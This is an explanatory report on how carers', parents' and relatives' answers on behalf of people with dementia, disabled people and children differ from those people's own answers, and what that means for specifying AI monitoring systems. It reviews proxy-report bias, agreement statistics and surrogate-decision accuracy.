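# When caregivers and parents speak for the users of AI systems: how proxy answers distort stated values, and how to weight and correct them

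## Who speaks for the users of an AI system, and why?

AI systems for people with dementia, disabled people and children are often designed around what a daughter, parent, support worker or doctor says about the user. Home monitoring for older people is a typical case. In June 2026 the Singapore company Hello Ello launched a home camera that detects falls, wandering and signs of distress and alerts relatives within 60 seconds. Relatives also get a summary of the parent's day every evening and can ask the app questions such as "Has Mum been up today?" In LiveNews.co.nz's *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera* (2026), a company press release, the founder says the goal is to help families know when to step in.

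If designers ask a daughter whether an AI monitoring system should report her mother's movements, she may well think of a fall that nobody heard about. Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families*, describes a product that began after the founder's mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. The mother may have other concerns. Older adults in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about giving up their homes, and they insisted on being able to switch the monitoring off. Berridge (2019), in *Do older adults and their children agree*, interviewed mothers and adult children separately and found that the children liked location tracking, in-home sensors and web-cameras more than their mothers did. One plausible reason, given in *Control Matters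 in Elder Care Technology*, is that the risks and benefits of monitoring are different for parent and child.

The mother is the *primary user*, the person who will use the AI system or be observed by it, and whose values are at issue. (Hello Ello, by contrast, calls the caregivers its "core users.") The daughter is a *proxy*, a person who answers on behalf of a primary user. Parents, guardians, paid carers and clinicians can all be proxies. The mother's answer about herself is a *self-report*. Researchers who study the two together call them a *dyad*.

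A *proxy stakeholder* is a proxy who takes part in designing a technology in order to represent its primary users. Wang, Madugalla and colleagues (2026) introduced the concept to software engineering in *A Proxy-Stakeholder Approach to Requirements Engineering for Inclusive Navigation*. They distinguish proxy stakeholders from indirect stakeholders, whom a system merely affects. In law, "proxy" can mean an authorized representative, but technology researchers use it for anyone who helps convey a primary user's opinions, with or without legal authority (Dai and Moffatt, 2021, *Surfacing the Voices of People with Dementia*).

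What the daughter says then enters a *specification process*, the steps by which views about what an AI system should do become requirements, default settings, written rules, training data or tests. Wang and colleagues' study shows one such step. They surveyed 80 carers and professionals about navigation software for people with cognitive impairments, and interviewed 15 more. One interviewee said that live updates on the user's location made it easier to feel confident about intervening. All three family caregivers in the interviews wanted something similar, and real-time monitoring became the first design recommendation for carers' software. Wang and colleagues said that users should be able to decline the monitoring, but the people who would be tracked had not taken part in the interviews.

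### Three things a "yes" can mean

If the daughter answers "yes, report her movements", she may mean that her mother would say yes, that the reports would be good for her mother whatever her mother would say, or that she herself would sleep better. The first is a report of the mother's view, the second is a judgment about the mother's interests, and the third is a statement of the daughter's own needs. If a design team records only the "yes", nobody can later tell from the data which one she meant.

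The interviewee who wanted location updates seemed to be stating a carer's need, which is legitimate. Dai and Moffatt note that carers are sometimes stakeholders in their own right, and a monitoring product that exhausts the daughter won't help the mother for long. But it is a problem when a requirements document lists a carer's need as something the primary user wants. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to mark whether a proxy is speaking for the user or from their own perspective, and to tag every piece of data with the proxy's role.

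Carers' own needs can also favour less monitoring. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care*, a man who had put a camera in his mother's room described his discomfort at seeing her change clothes. Another interviewee complained that the equipment meant to stop his father from getting lost also filmed the rest of the family in the living room.

In *Quality of life in dementia*, patients rated their own lives on a 13-item questionnaire, carers rated the patients' lives on the same items, and carers also completed a version about themselves. Health researchers can use the three scores to at least check whether carers who rate their own lives lower also rate the patient's life lower.

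### Why designers turn to proxies

Caregivers and parents usually speak for users because the users have difficulty communicating. Interviews and questionnaires require memory, attention and some ability to reflect on one's own behaviour, and dementia or an intellectual disability can impair all of these. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment use generative AI. They interviewed 31 of them and, for the other 14, whose clinical assessments ruled out an interview, talked to seven doctors and seven family members instead. All 31 interviewees had mild or moderate impairment, so everything the study reports about its 11 severely impaired people comes from a doctor or a relative. This matters for the finding that tensions between safety and autonomy become less visible as impairment gets worse, because the informant also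 changes when impairment becomes severe. Meng and colleagues use the carers' accounts as evidence of observable behaviour and of the carers' own understanding, not as a substitute for the person's experience.

Designers working with children who have communication disorders have brought in parents, teachers and speech-language pathologists. *Using Participatory Design with Proxies with Children with Limited Communication* (2017) describes a method in which these adults add to whatever the child can contribute directly. Proxies are also used when research could harm the users themselves. *How we do user research when we can't speak to real users* (2019), by DWP Digital, the team that builds services for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, gives as one reason for talking to support workers, physicians or charities that the research may remind people of past trauma.

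Consent rules also make proxy answers more likely. Researchers generally need a parent's permission to interview a minor, and Meng and colleagues obtained carers' consent as well as the participant's own where cognitive capacity was limited. The researcher has therefore already been in contact with the parent or carer before the interview starts, and can easily ask that person for answers too.

Access and money are also reasons to use proxies. *Proxy design* (Islind, Lundin and colleagues, 2023) offers its method for users who are "vulnerable or unreachable". Proxies are much easier to reach. Wang and colleagues found their 80 survey respondents through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, between October 2023 and January 2024. Wang and colleagues describe participatory research with people who have cognitive impairments as resource-intensive and hard to scale.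 For a company, the relative may also be the customer. Hello Ello designed its camera for adult children, so asking adult children what they want is ordinary market research.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Wang and colleagues mention a long-standing prejudice in software engineering that people with intellectual or cognitive impairments are unreliable informants. But Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can reliably rate their own quality of life, so a diagnosis alone is a poor reason to use a proxy.

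### Two ways to put the question

When a team asks the daughter to act as a proxy, her answer depends on how the question is worded. The interviewer can ask what the person would answer (the *proxy-patient perspective*) or what the proxy herself thinks of the person's situation (the *proxy-proxy perspective*). Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, illustrate the difference with pain. The proxy can be asked how much pain the patient would report if they could communicate, or how much pain the proxy thinks the patient is in. For the home assistant, the two questions would be "Would your mother want you to receive these reports?" and "Do you think you should receive them?"

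Neither wording is always right. Dagne and colleagues asked carers which perspective was most useful when talking to health professionals. For pain in dementia, 11 of 29 chose to answer as the person would, citing empathy and keeping the person included. For symptoms of multiple sclerosis, 19 of 55 preferred to give their own view, which they thought more objective. The samples are tiny and the preferences split, but the carers clearly saw answering as the person would and giving their own view as different tasks. Dagne and colleagues know of no evidence that proxies actually take the perspective they are instructed to take.

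Professionals also mix up the perspectives. Lapin, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting*, reviewed 39 guidelines, standards and questionnaires and found that only 12 gave any guidance on which perspective a proxy should take. The US and European drug regulators define a proxy as someone who answers as if they were the patient, and discourage proxy reporting unless self-report is impossible. Lapin and colleagues classify the QOL-AD, a widely used dementia questionnaire, under the proxy-patient perspective. Engel and colleagues classify its family version under the proxy-proxy perspective, because its instructions call for the proxy's own view of the relative's situation. If specialists can disagree about which perspective a standard form uses, a software team writing its own survey is unlikely to get this right by accident.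 One remedy, from *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, is to print separate answer boxes for the proxy's own view and for what the person would say.

The two perspectives resemble two standards for making decisions on another person's behalf. Under *substituted judgment*, a surrogate chooses what the person would have chosen, while under *best interests* the surrogate chooses what is best for the person. Substituted judgment fits the proxy-patient question well, and *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* uses the term for that instruction. Best interests fits the proxy-proxy question more loosely, because a daughter's opinion of what is good for her mother is evidence about her mother's interests and can be wrong. Asking a proxy to answer from either perspective also doesn't give the proxy authority to decide.

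### Measuring the gap: bias and noise

The *inter-rater gap* is the difference between a self-report and a proxy report on the same question. Suppose five mothers rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would want a home assistant to report their movements. Each mother's daughter then estimates her mother's rating. The table shows the estimates from two imaginary sets of daughters.

| | Mother A | Mother B | Mother C | Mother D | Mother E | Average |
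|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers' own answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Daughters with a constant error | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Daughters with scattered errors | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

In the middle row, every daughter's answer is 2 points too high. Error that runs in the same direction for every person is called *bias*. The bottom row shows *noise*, error that scatters in both directions and cancels out in the average, with two daughters' answers 2 points too high, two 2 points too low and one right.

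Researchers use two statistics to describe such gaps. The *standardized mean difference* (SMD) is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. The standard deviation in every row here is about 1.58, so the SMD for the constant-error daughters is 2 / 1.58, or about 1.3. The SMD for the scattered daughters is zero, although four of the five misread their mothers.

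The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how closely paired ratings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Engel and colleagues use the common labels of poor for values below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9, and excellent above that. The scattered daughters have a poor ICC of about 0.24. The constant-error daughters have a moderate ICC of about 0.56, even though none of them gave her mother's answer. Both figures come from the version of the ICC that counts a constant shift as disagreement. A version that measures only consistency would give the constant-error daughters a 1. A study that reports only the SMD can therefore miss noise, and one that reports only the ICC can understate bias.

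The distinction matters most when a team tries to fix the problem by asking more people. Write the shared bias as b, and the standard deviation of the noise as σ. If the proxies' errors are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of an average over n proxies is

b² + σ²/n

With b and σ both at 2 points, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is about 2.8 points with one proxy, 2.2 with four and 2.0 with a hundred. Averaging a hundred proxies removes nearly all of the noise but leaves the bias, so even a survey of ten thousand daughters would still be off by about 2 points.

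The usual quality checks in interview research also miss assumptions that all the participants share. Wang and colleagues stopped recruiting when new interviews produced almost no new themes, then took their findings back to eight participants, who confirmed them. Both steps are good practice, but they show only that carers and support workers recognize one another's accounts.

Mixing different kinds of proxy can also help, because proxies who judge by different standards probably have different biases. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* summarizes a Dutch study suggesting that care staff may compare a resident with other residents, while relatives compare the resident with the person they used to know. Averaging the two groups' answers changes b, but whether it brings b closer to zero depends on the direction of each group's bias, which can be determined only from self-reports.

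All of this treats the mother's answer as correct. That seems right for her values, because a proxy asked whether she wants the reports is trying to match her own considered answer. It is less clear for facts. A woman who tells no one about a fall is a poor source on how often she falls, and Wang and colleagues give the example of a person who never mentions a fear of getting lost that a carer knows about. A daughter can know how often her mother falls and still misjudge what her mother wants done about it.

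### The claim about safety and control

A common suspicion is that when a proxy and a primary user answer the same question about what an AI system should do, the proxy tends to give more weight to preventing harm and to other people's oversight, and less to privacy, freedom and the right to take a risk. In the terms of the example, b would be above zero. A larger survey would average out random noise, but if the gap is a bias, it would make the wrong default setting look well supported.

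The claim is narrower than saying that proxies and primary users disagree. Proxies commonly rate a person's wellbeing as worse than the person does, but that doesn't by itself show that they want to track the person. The wording of the question also has to be ruled out as a cause, since a daughter who was asked for her own opinion and gave it has not misreported her mother's. Some relatives also don't fit the claim. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, long-distance caregivers who were only children valued the safety alerts, but many of them thought a parent's wishes should come first, and one compared life under that much monitoring to boarding school.

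## How far do proxy answers differ from people's own in health and disability research?

Testing the claim about safety and control requires asking a proxy and the primary user the same question. Health researchers have collected such paired answers for decades. They ask about wellbeing, such as how someone's memory is or how often they are in pain, rather than what people want, so their results can't settle the claim. But the results show how big the gap between the two answers can get, and whether a better-worded question closes it.

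### Dementia, and the effect of the wording

Engel and colleagues pooled 96 studies, published between 1999 and 2023, in which people with dementia and their proxies filled in the same quality-of-life questionnaire. Family carers were the proxies in 82 of the studies. The review contains 635 comparisons of a group's average self-report with the average proxy report. A positive SMD in the table means that people with dementia rated their own quality of life higher than their proxies did.

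| Perspective | Observations | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's own view (proxy-proxy) | 501 | 0.532 | 0.456 to 0.609 |
| As the person would answer (proxy-patient) | 62 | 0.250 | 0.116 to 0.384 |
| Not stated | 72 | 0.594 | 0.469 to 0.718 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.532 means a random self-rating would be higher than a random proxy rating about 65 times in 100. With an SMD of 0.250 that falls to 57, and with no gap it would be 50.

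The pooled figures are weaker evidence than they seem that asking a daughter to answer as her mother would, instead of asking for her own view, cuts the gap in half, because the two perspectives mostly come with different questionnaires. The QOL-AD accounts for 478 of the 501 observations in which proxies gave their own view, while versions of another dementia questionnaire, the DEMQOL, account for 36 of the 62 in which they answered as the person would. Unlike on the other questionnaires, proxies scored quality of life slightly higher on the DEMQOL than the people with dementia did (94.3 against 92.2). The pooled averages don't show whether that comes from the perspective or from the DEMQOL's own questions. On the QOL-AD, which some teams used with each perspective, the gap was 4.2 points when proxies gave their own view and 4.3 when they answered as the person would, though only three studies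 contributed to the second figure.

Studies that ask the same proxies both questions are better evidence, and Engel and colleagues found two. In one, people with dementia rated themselves 34.7 on average on the QOL-AD. Their carers put them at 32.1 when answering as the person would, and at 29.5 when giving their own view. The other used the EQ-5D-3L, a general health questionnaire on which 1 means full health. The average self-report was 0.609, while proxies gave 0.555 when answering as the person would and 0.492 from their own perspective. In both studies, asking proxies to answer as the person would removed about half of the gap.

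Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, made the same comparison in ten Australian care homes and got a different result. They interviewed 63 residents, 22 with no cognitive impairment and 41 with mild to moderate impairment, and gave a relative of each resident both proxy versions of the QOL-ACC, a questionnaire covering six areas of life, including mobility, pain management and independence. A score of 1 means full quality of life, and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Residents' own answers averaged 0.768. Relatives' answers averaged 0.666 when they gave their own view and 0.642, slightly further from the residents' average, when they tried to answer as the resident would.

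The difference between 0.666 and 0.642 could easily be chance. Individual pairs agreed a little better when relatives answered as the resident would, with a concordance correlation (a measure much like the ICC) of 0.557 instead of 0.507. So the wording may have reduced the noise slightly, but there is no sign that it reduced the bias. The study is limited because every relative gave their own view first, which may have anchored the second answer, and because 11 of the 63 rarely or never visited.

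The wording probably matters, but the claim that it halves the gap rests mainly on two studies, and it doesn't make proxies interchangeable with the people they speak for. Across the six studies in the review that reported an ICC, the pooled value was 0.36 when proxies answered as the person would and 0.26 when they gave their own view, both of which indicate poor agreement. In the care homes, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between residents' and relatives' scores covered more than half of the QOL-ACC scale.

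The size of the gap also varies widely between studies. Engel and colleagues attribute 98% of the variation in the proxy-proxy results to differences between the studies rather than chance. One such difference is the severity of dementia. When proxies gave their own view, the SMD was 0.389 for mild dementia, 0.736 for moderate and 1.277 for severe, though the last figure rests on only four observations. When proxies answered as the person would, they rated people with mild or moderate dementia as slightly better off than those people rated themselves. That result rests on five observations and could be chance, but it is a reason not to apply 0.53, or any other single number, to all carers.

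The gap matters in practice when an organisation mixes proxy answers with people's own. Australia is rolling out the QOL-ACC to more than 2,700 care homes, and the results will feed into public star ratings. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a home where many residents can't answer for themselves may get a lower score simply because relatives are answering.

### Children and their parents

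Budha and Ghimire (2026), in *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*, interviewed 105 children aged 8 to 18 at a hospital clinic in Kathmandu, and the parent or main caregiver who came with them. Both answered the PedsQL, a 23-item questionnaire about everyday problems, on which 100 is the best possible score.

| Area of life | Children's average | Parents' average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
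| Physical | 73.3 | 74.4 | 0.613 |
| Emotional | 65.1 | 68.3 | 0.523 |
| Social | 73.5 | 74.3 | 0.188 |
| School | 62.8 | 64.8 | 0.172 |
| Total | 68.8 | 70.4 | 0.405 |

Parents' averages are slightly higher than their children's on every line. Agreement within pairs is moderate for physical and emotional functioning and very poor for friendships and school.

The social figure needs some care, though. On three of the five social questions, 104 of the 105 parents said the problem almost never occurred. An ICC depends on variation between people, so it drops when nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if most pairs match. On getting along with other teenagers, 93 of the children gave that answer too. The parents may have known little about their children's friendships, or they may have given the interviewer a polite standard answer. The paper also prints identical confidence intervals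 for the social and school results, so at least one is probably a mistake.

The Kathmandu total of 0.405 is typical. *Are We Agreed?* (Khanna, Khadka and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies in which children and proxies rated the child's health on general questionnaires, and found a pooled ICC of 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.61. Results varied widely between these studies too, and neither the type of proxy nor the child's age explained the variation.

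Khanna and colleagues also pooled agreement on separate areas of life, using kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. On one questionnaire, kappa was 0.78 for vision and 0.64 for walking, but only 0.27 for emotion and 0.23 for thinking and memory. On that evidence, the Kathmandu parents did unusually well on emotions. In *Parent-child agreement in pediatric HRQoL measured by PedsQL*, a review for a November 2026 conference, Favaro and Kambarev again found mostly poor to moderate agreement, which was lower on subjective matters. They also found more consistent agreement in chronic than in acute illness, possibly because parents of chronically ill children have had years of practice watching for symptoms.

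The direction of the gap is much less consistent for children than for people with dementia. *Parent-child agreement across child health-related quality of life instruments*, a review of 19 studies, reported that parents overestimate the wellbeing of healthy children and underestimate that of ill ones. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2021) pooled 30 studies in *A comparison of self-reported and proxy-reported health utilities in children* and found some support for this pattern. On a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health), proxies scored children in the general population 0.034 higher than the children scored themselves, but scored children with asthma 0.034 lower and children with impaired mobility 0.059 lower. However, proxies also gave higher scores than the young people themselves for those who were overweight (0.059 higher) or had pelvic inflammatory disease (0.123 higher), so parents don't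 reliably underestimate the wellbeing of ill children.

Results from single studies using the PedsQL are just as mixed. In *Health-Related Quality of Life in Kindergarten Children with Developmental Language Disorder*, mothers rated their children far higher than the children rated themselves, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was about zero. In *Aligning Perspectives*, a study of 29 autistic adolescents and their parents, the parents gave lower ratings. Parents also gave much lower ratings in *Health-related quality of life and subjective well-being among children aged 9–12 years*, a survey in Shandong, China.

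| Children in the study | Their own average | Parents' average |
|---|---|---|
| With HIV, Kathmandu | 68.8 | 70.4 |
| With a language disorder, kindergarten age | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| Autistic adolescents | 62.7 | 55.7 |
| Aged 9 to 12, Shandong | 83.5 | 68.6 |

The Shandong survey also included a separate questionnaire on subjective wellbeing, on which parents rated their children slightly higher than the children rated themselves (31.2 against 30.9). Parents can apparently err in opposite directions on two questionnaires in the same survey. If so, researchers can't assume that a bias measured on one question carries over to another, and certainly not from a question about health to one about privacy.

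Individual proxy answers can also be far from people's own even when the averages are close. *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions* found that the total scores of children and adolescents with chronic pain did not differ significantly, on average, from those their parents gave. But only 30% of parents came within 4.5 points of their child's total score, the smallest difference that matters clinically, and the differences in individual families extended roughly 40 points in either direction.

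### Disabled adults

Proxy answers can be biased even in disability surveys, which ask about more factual matters, such as whether a person has trouble walking or hearing. Todorov and Kirchner, in *Bias in proxies' reports of disability*, analysed the US National Health Interview Survey on Disability of 1994–1995, in which some people answered for themselves and others had a proxy answer for them. After adjusting for demographic differences, they found that proxies reported too few disabilities for adults under 65 and too many for people aged 65 or over.

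This survey is harder to interpret than the studies of pairs because it didn't collect two answers about every person. Grau and Markesich (2021), in *Exploring Proxy Response Bias in a Large-Scale Survey of People with Disabilities*, note that proxies are more likely to answer for people who are older, less educated or in worse health. A man who is out at work when the interviewer calls is probably healthier than average, and a woman of 85 who can't come to the phone is probably less healthy. That alone could produce the pattern of too few disabilities at younger ages and too many at older ones, even if every proxy answered perfectly. For a much fairer comparison, Todorov and Kirchner also looked at people who had all reported the same disability themselves in one phase of the survey, but differed in whether they or a proxy answered in the other. Their paper's title makes clear that they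 see the problem as bias and not merely a matter of who needs a proxy.

The age reversal fits the idea that proxies rely on what they expect of a person, overlooking a problem in a man of 40 and assuming one in a woman of 80, though other explanations are possible. *Perceptions of disability* adds that proxies draw on different information from the people they answer for, and that earlier comparisons had found no consistent difference between proxy answers and people's own. There is therefore no good basis for saying that proxies always exaggerate when they answer factual questions about disability.

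Outside observers do seem to err in one direction about disabled people's wellbeing, by underestimating it. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people in the late 1990s and reported that 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Most outsiders would expect otherwise, a mismatch that Albrecht and Devlieger called the "disability paradox". In *Beyond benchmarks*, a review of research on children with developmental and learning disabilities, Snead (2026) writes that disabled people reported similar levels of happiness whether their impairments were more or less severe. Snead credits findings like these with helping to move the field away from counting deficits.

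In a published reply to Albrecht and Devlieger, Koch called the paradox an illusion. This is a fair point, because the result is paradoxical only to someone who already assumed that a disabled life must be a bad one. Sceptics about the ratings can object that only 54% of the group called their lives good or excellent, and that people who have lowered their expectations may tick "good" for a life they would once have called poor. These objections could both be right, since outsiders may be prejudiced about disabled lives and some disabled people may also have learned to expect too little.

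### Why the two answers differ

Some of what matters in a person's life, such as lying awake at night, is invisible to other people. In Kathmandu, 45 children said that they sometimes had low energy, but only 17 parents said so of their child. For trouble sleeping, the figures were 17 children and 2 parents. Missing problems like these would make proxies too optimistic, while missing pleasures would make them too pessimistic. Hidden experiences therefore explain why proxy answers differ from people's own better than they explain why proxies would err consistently in one direction.

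How easily others can observe something doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. The autistic adolescents and their parents gave nearly the same average score for emotions (54.5 and 52.5), which are hard to observe, and differed most on social functioning (69.2 and 54.2), much of which parents can see. Hutchinson and colleagues found the best agreement on mobility, as expected, but some of the worst on activities, which relatives should also be able to observe.

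A better explanation for the autistic adolescents may be that parents and teenagers apply different standards. A parent might count the teenager's friends and compare the number with a sibling's, while the teenager has as much company as they want. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers. Care staff judge in a similar way, by looking at other residents, whereas relatives look back at the person's past. This fits the pooled figures for proxies who gave their own view, where the gap was wider for family (0.556) than for professional carers (0.446). Engel and colleagues also suggest that relatives empathise better than staff when they have to answer as the person would, but the two figures behind this, 0.228 and 0.232, are practically the same.

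If the answers differ because people used different standards, nobody has necessarily made a mistake. The same woman can be "worse than five years ago" and "better than most people here."

Carers' own burden and mood are another likely influence. In *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome*, which covers 28 children with a rare genetic disease, parents with a better quality of life gave their child higher ratings. In White-Koning and colleagues' 2007 study of 500 European children with cerebral palsy, parents rated their children lower than the children rated themselves in most areas, especially parents under high stress. But when children reported severe pain, their parents were more likely to rate them as better off than the children rated themselves, which is consistent with parents failing to notice some of the pain.

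These are correlations, and they could run in the other direction. A child who is doing badly makes a parent's life harder, so a stressed parent might be giving the more accurate report. Engel and colleagues wanted to test whether carer burden widens the gap in dementia, but too few of the studies had recorded it. In *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, Manzhuova, Saliev and colleagues (2026) mention "protective projection" as one possible reason why parents of children with cancer report more impairment than the children do. Of the proposed causes, this is the closest to the claim about safety, since it suggests that fear for a person affects how someone describes them. They offer it only as a possibility, not as a measured effect.

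Finally, people adapt to illness and disability by finding new routines, giving up some goals and taking up others, and a relative who is still mourning the old life may not adapt as quickly. Manzhuova and colleagues describe a review of long-term leukaemia survivors in which 13 studies found a worse quality of life than in healthy people, 8 found no difference and 3 found a better one. One possible reason is "response shift", a change in survivors' internal standard for a good life.

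Adaptation can mean that a person's life really has become good again, in which case a proxy who rates it as poor is wrong. It can also mean that the person has only started to use the scale differently, in which case the two of them may agree about everything except which number to circle. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using questionnaires alone.

### Self-reports can be wrong too

Dementia can take away people's awareness of their own difficulties. A woman who has forgotten that she fell on Tuesday may say that her week went well. The gap between proxy answers and people's own widens as dementia becomes more severe. This could be because people lose that awareness, or because proxies find it harder to understand them.

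The care home results help test whether lost awareness explains why residents rate their lives higher than their relatives do. Residents with cognitive impairment rated their lives about the same as residents without it (0.759 and 0.786), which could mean that they had lost awareness or that their lives were about as good. But the 22 residents without impairment also rated their lives higher than their relatives did, whether the relatives gave their own view (0.715) or what they thought the resident would say (0.679). Loss of awareness can't explain that gap, though 22 people is thin evidence. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite work in which residents thought aloud while completing the QOL-ACC. Those who scored at least 17 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and reasoning could answer reliably, and only five of the 63 residents scored lower.

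Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes whatever the question, is a different problem. It is a particular worry with people who depend on the person asking or who find the questions hard to follow. Its effect depends on the wording. Someone who agrees with everything will look contented if the items describe good things and miserable if they describe problems, as the PedsQL items do. So acquiescence is a poor explanation for a gap that keeps the same direction across questionnaires with different wording.

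Other people can also influence a self-report directly. Engel and colleagues warn that in some dementia studies the proxy may have helped the person fill in the form. Khanna and colleagues describe a study of children with asthma in which parent-child agreement on one questionnaire was 0.02 when they answered separately and 0.55 when they worked out an answer together. The conversation may have helped the parents understand their children better, or the children may have gone along with their parents' answers.

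Experts also disagree about the age at which children can answer for themselves. Manzhuova and colleagues say that children as young as five can do it reliably with a questionnaire made for their age. Khanna and colleagues cite an expert task force that found too little evidence for children under eight.

A little algebra shows how much a gap can reveal about who is right. Suppose that a person's real wellbeing is T, that self-reports are too high by b₁ on average, and that proxy reports are too high by b₂. Then the average gap is

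(T + b₁) − (T + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

The real level T cancels out of the gap. If the gap is half a standard deviation, proxies may be half a standard deviation too low, the people themselves may be that much too high, or proxies may be a quarter too low and the people a quarter too high. More pairs would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which of these is true.

To tell whether a proxy's answer or the person's own is more accurate, researchers need a third source of evidence. Such evidence exists for falls, hospital visits and how far someone walks in a day, but not for pain, loneliness or contentment. Questions about those are about how life feels to the person, so it seems right to presume strongly that the person's own answer is correct. That presumption weakens when someone plainly doesn't understand the question, but not merely because the answer surprises a relative.

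### A rating of wellbeing is not a value

None of these gaps shows that proxies want to protect people more. A daughter who thinks her mother's life has got worse may want a camera in the living room, or she may want her mother to get out more while she still can. The parents of the kindergarten children rated their children's lives as much *better* than the children did, but they could still be very strict about what they allow.

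In some studies, the scoring method makes this separation quite strict. The QOL-ACC, for example, weights some areas of life more heavily than others, based on a survey of 953 older people who receive care. Hutchinson and colleagues applied the same weights to everyone's answers, so a relative who cares much more about safety than independence can't bring those priorities into the score. The gap between 0.768 and 0.666 comes entirely from differences in how residents and relatives described the resident's life.

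A few studies come closer to measuring values because they ask people to make a trade. The standard gamble asks how high a risk of death people would accept in return for a cure, and the smaller the risk they would accept, the less bad the condition is taken to be. Jiang and colleagues pooled standard gamble results for teenagers born extremely small or extremely early. The parents' values were 0.065 higher than the teenagers', which means the parents would accept a risk of death about 6.5 percentage points lower. They may have thought the teenagers' health was better than the teenagers did, or they may have been less willing to gamble with a child's life. Either disagreement, about wellbeing or about risk, could produce the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to describe a situation fully and ask both people what they would choose, as studies of treatment decisions do.

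## How well can relatives predict what a person would choose?

Researchers who study treatment decisions describe an imaginary illness to a patient and ask whether they would want a particular treatment. A relative reads the same description and tries to predict the patient's answer without seeing it, and the researchers count the matches. This is the proxy-patient question with a choice as the answer instead of a rating. In medicine, a *surrogate* is someone who decides about treatment when the patient can't.

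*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 of these studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already talked to them about treatment.

More than 90% of the scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save or sustain life, such as a breathing machine for someone in a coma after a stroke. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, explains why the studies rely on imaginary cases. The ideal test would compare a surrogate's decision with what the patient wants once incapacitated, which nobody can find out.

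Later work has mostly confirmed the 68% figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, found a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. But accuracy depends heavily on the scenario. In one study of 60 pairs in that review, it ranged from 17% to 97%. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found that spouses were wrong 13% of the time about a scenario of cognitive impairment and 26% of the time about one of physical pain.

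### Is 68% good?

An accuracy of 68% on yes-or-no questions is better than the 50% expected from a coin flip, but it may not reflect any knowledge of the individual patient, because patients' answers are rarely split evenly. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about any of them.

Write p for the share of patients who give the most common answer. Always guessing that answer is right with probability p. Now imagine surrogates who predict refusal as often as patients choose it, but have no idea which patients refuse. They are right with probability

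p² + (1 − p)²

The last column of the table gives kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for surrogates who predict in these proportions and are right 68% of the time.

| Share giving the most common answer | Always guessing that answer | Guessing blindly in the right proportions | Kappa at 68% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.24 |
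| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0 |

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. By this calculation, that would be true if 80% of patients gave the same answer, but it would understate surrogates' accuracy if opinions were more divided. The 68% figure comes from 151 scenarios in which opinions were divided to different degrees, so it has no single baseline. If people agree more about cognitive impairment than about pain, that may also help explain why the spouses did better on cognitive impairment.

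Always guessing the most common answer is wrong for everyone who would choose differently. If 70% of older people would refuse to have their movements reported, a designer who switches the reports off for everybody fails the other 30%. A daughter could help by knowing whether her mother is one of the exceptions, but an accuracy of 68% doesn't show that relatives can tell.

### Relatives predict their own wishes

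One reason for the errors is *projection*, which means predicting that the other person wants what you want. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) asked surrogates to predict another person's choices and to state their own choices in the same scenarios. One of the paper's two studies paired 60 college students with a parent, and the other paired 361 elderly outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's.

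Projection can be a reasonable strategy, though. If a mother and daughter want the same thing in 70% of scenarios, the daughter will predict her mother's choice correctly 70% of the time by giving her own answer. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates were right more often when they projected than when they predicted the opposite of their own wish. Most of the errors still came from projection, because surrogates also relied on their own wishes when the other person's were different.

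Surrogates may do this even when they understand the task. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), surrogates believed the decision should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own. Clear instructions may help somewhat. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers explicitly told relatives to use substituted judgment.

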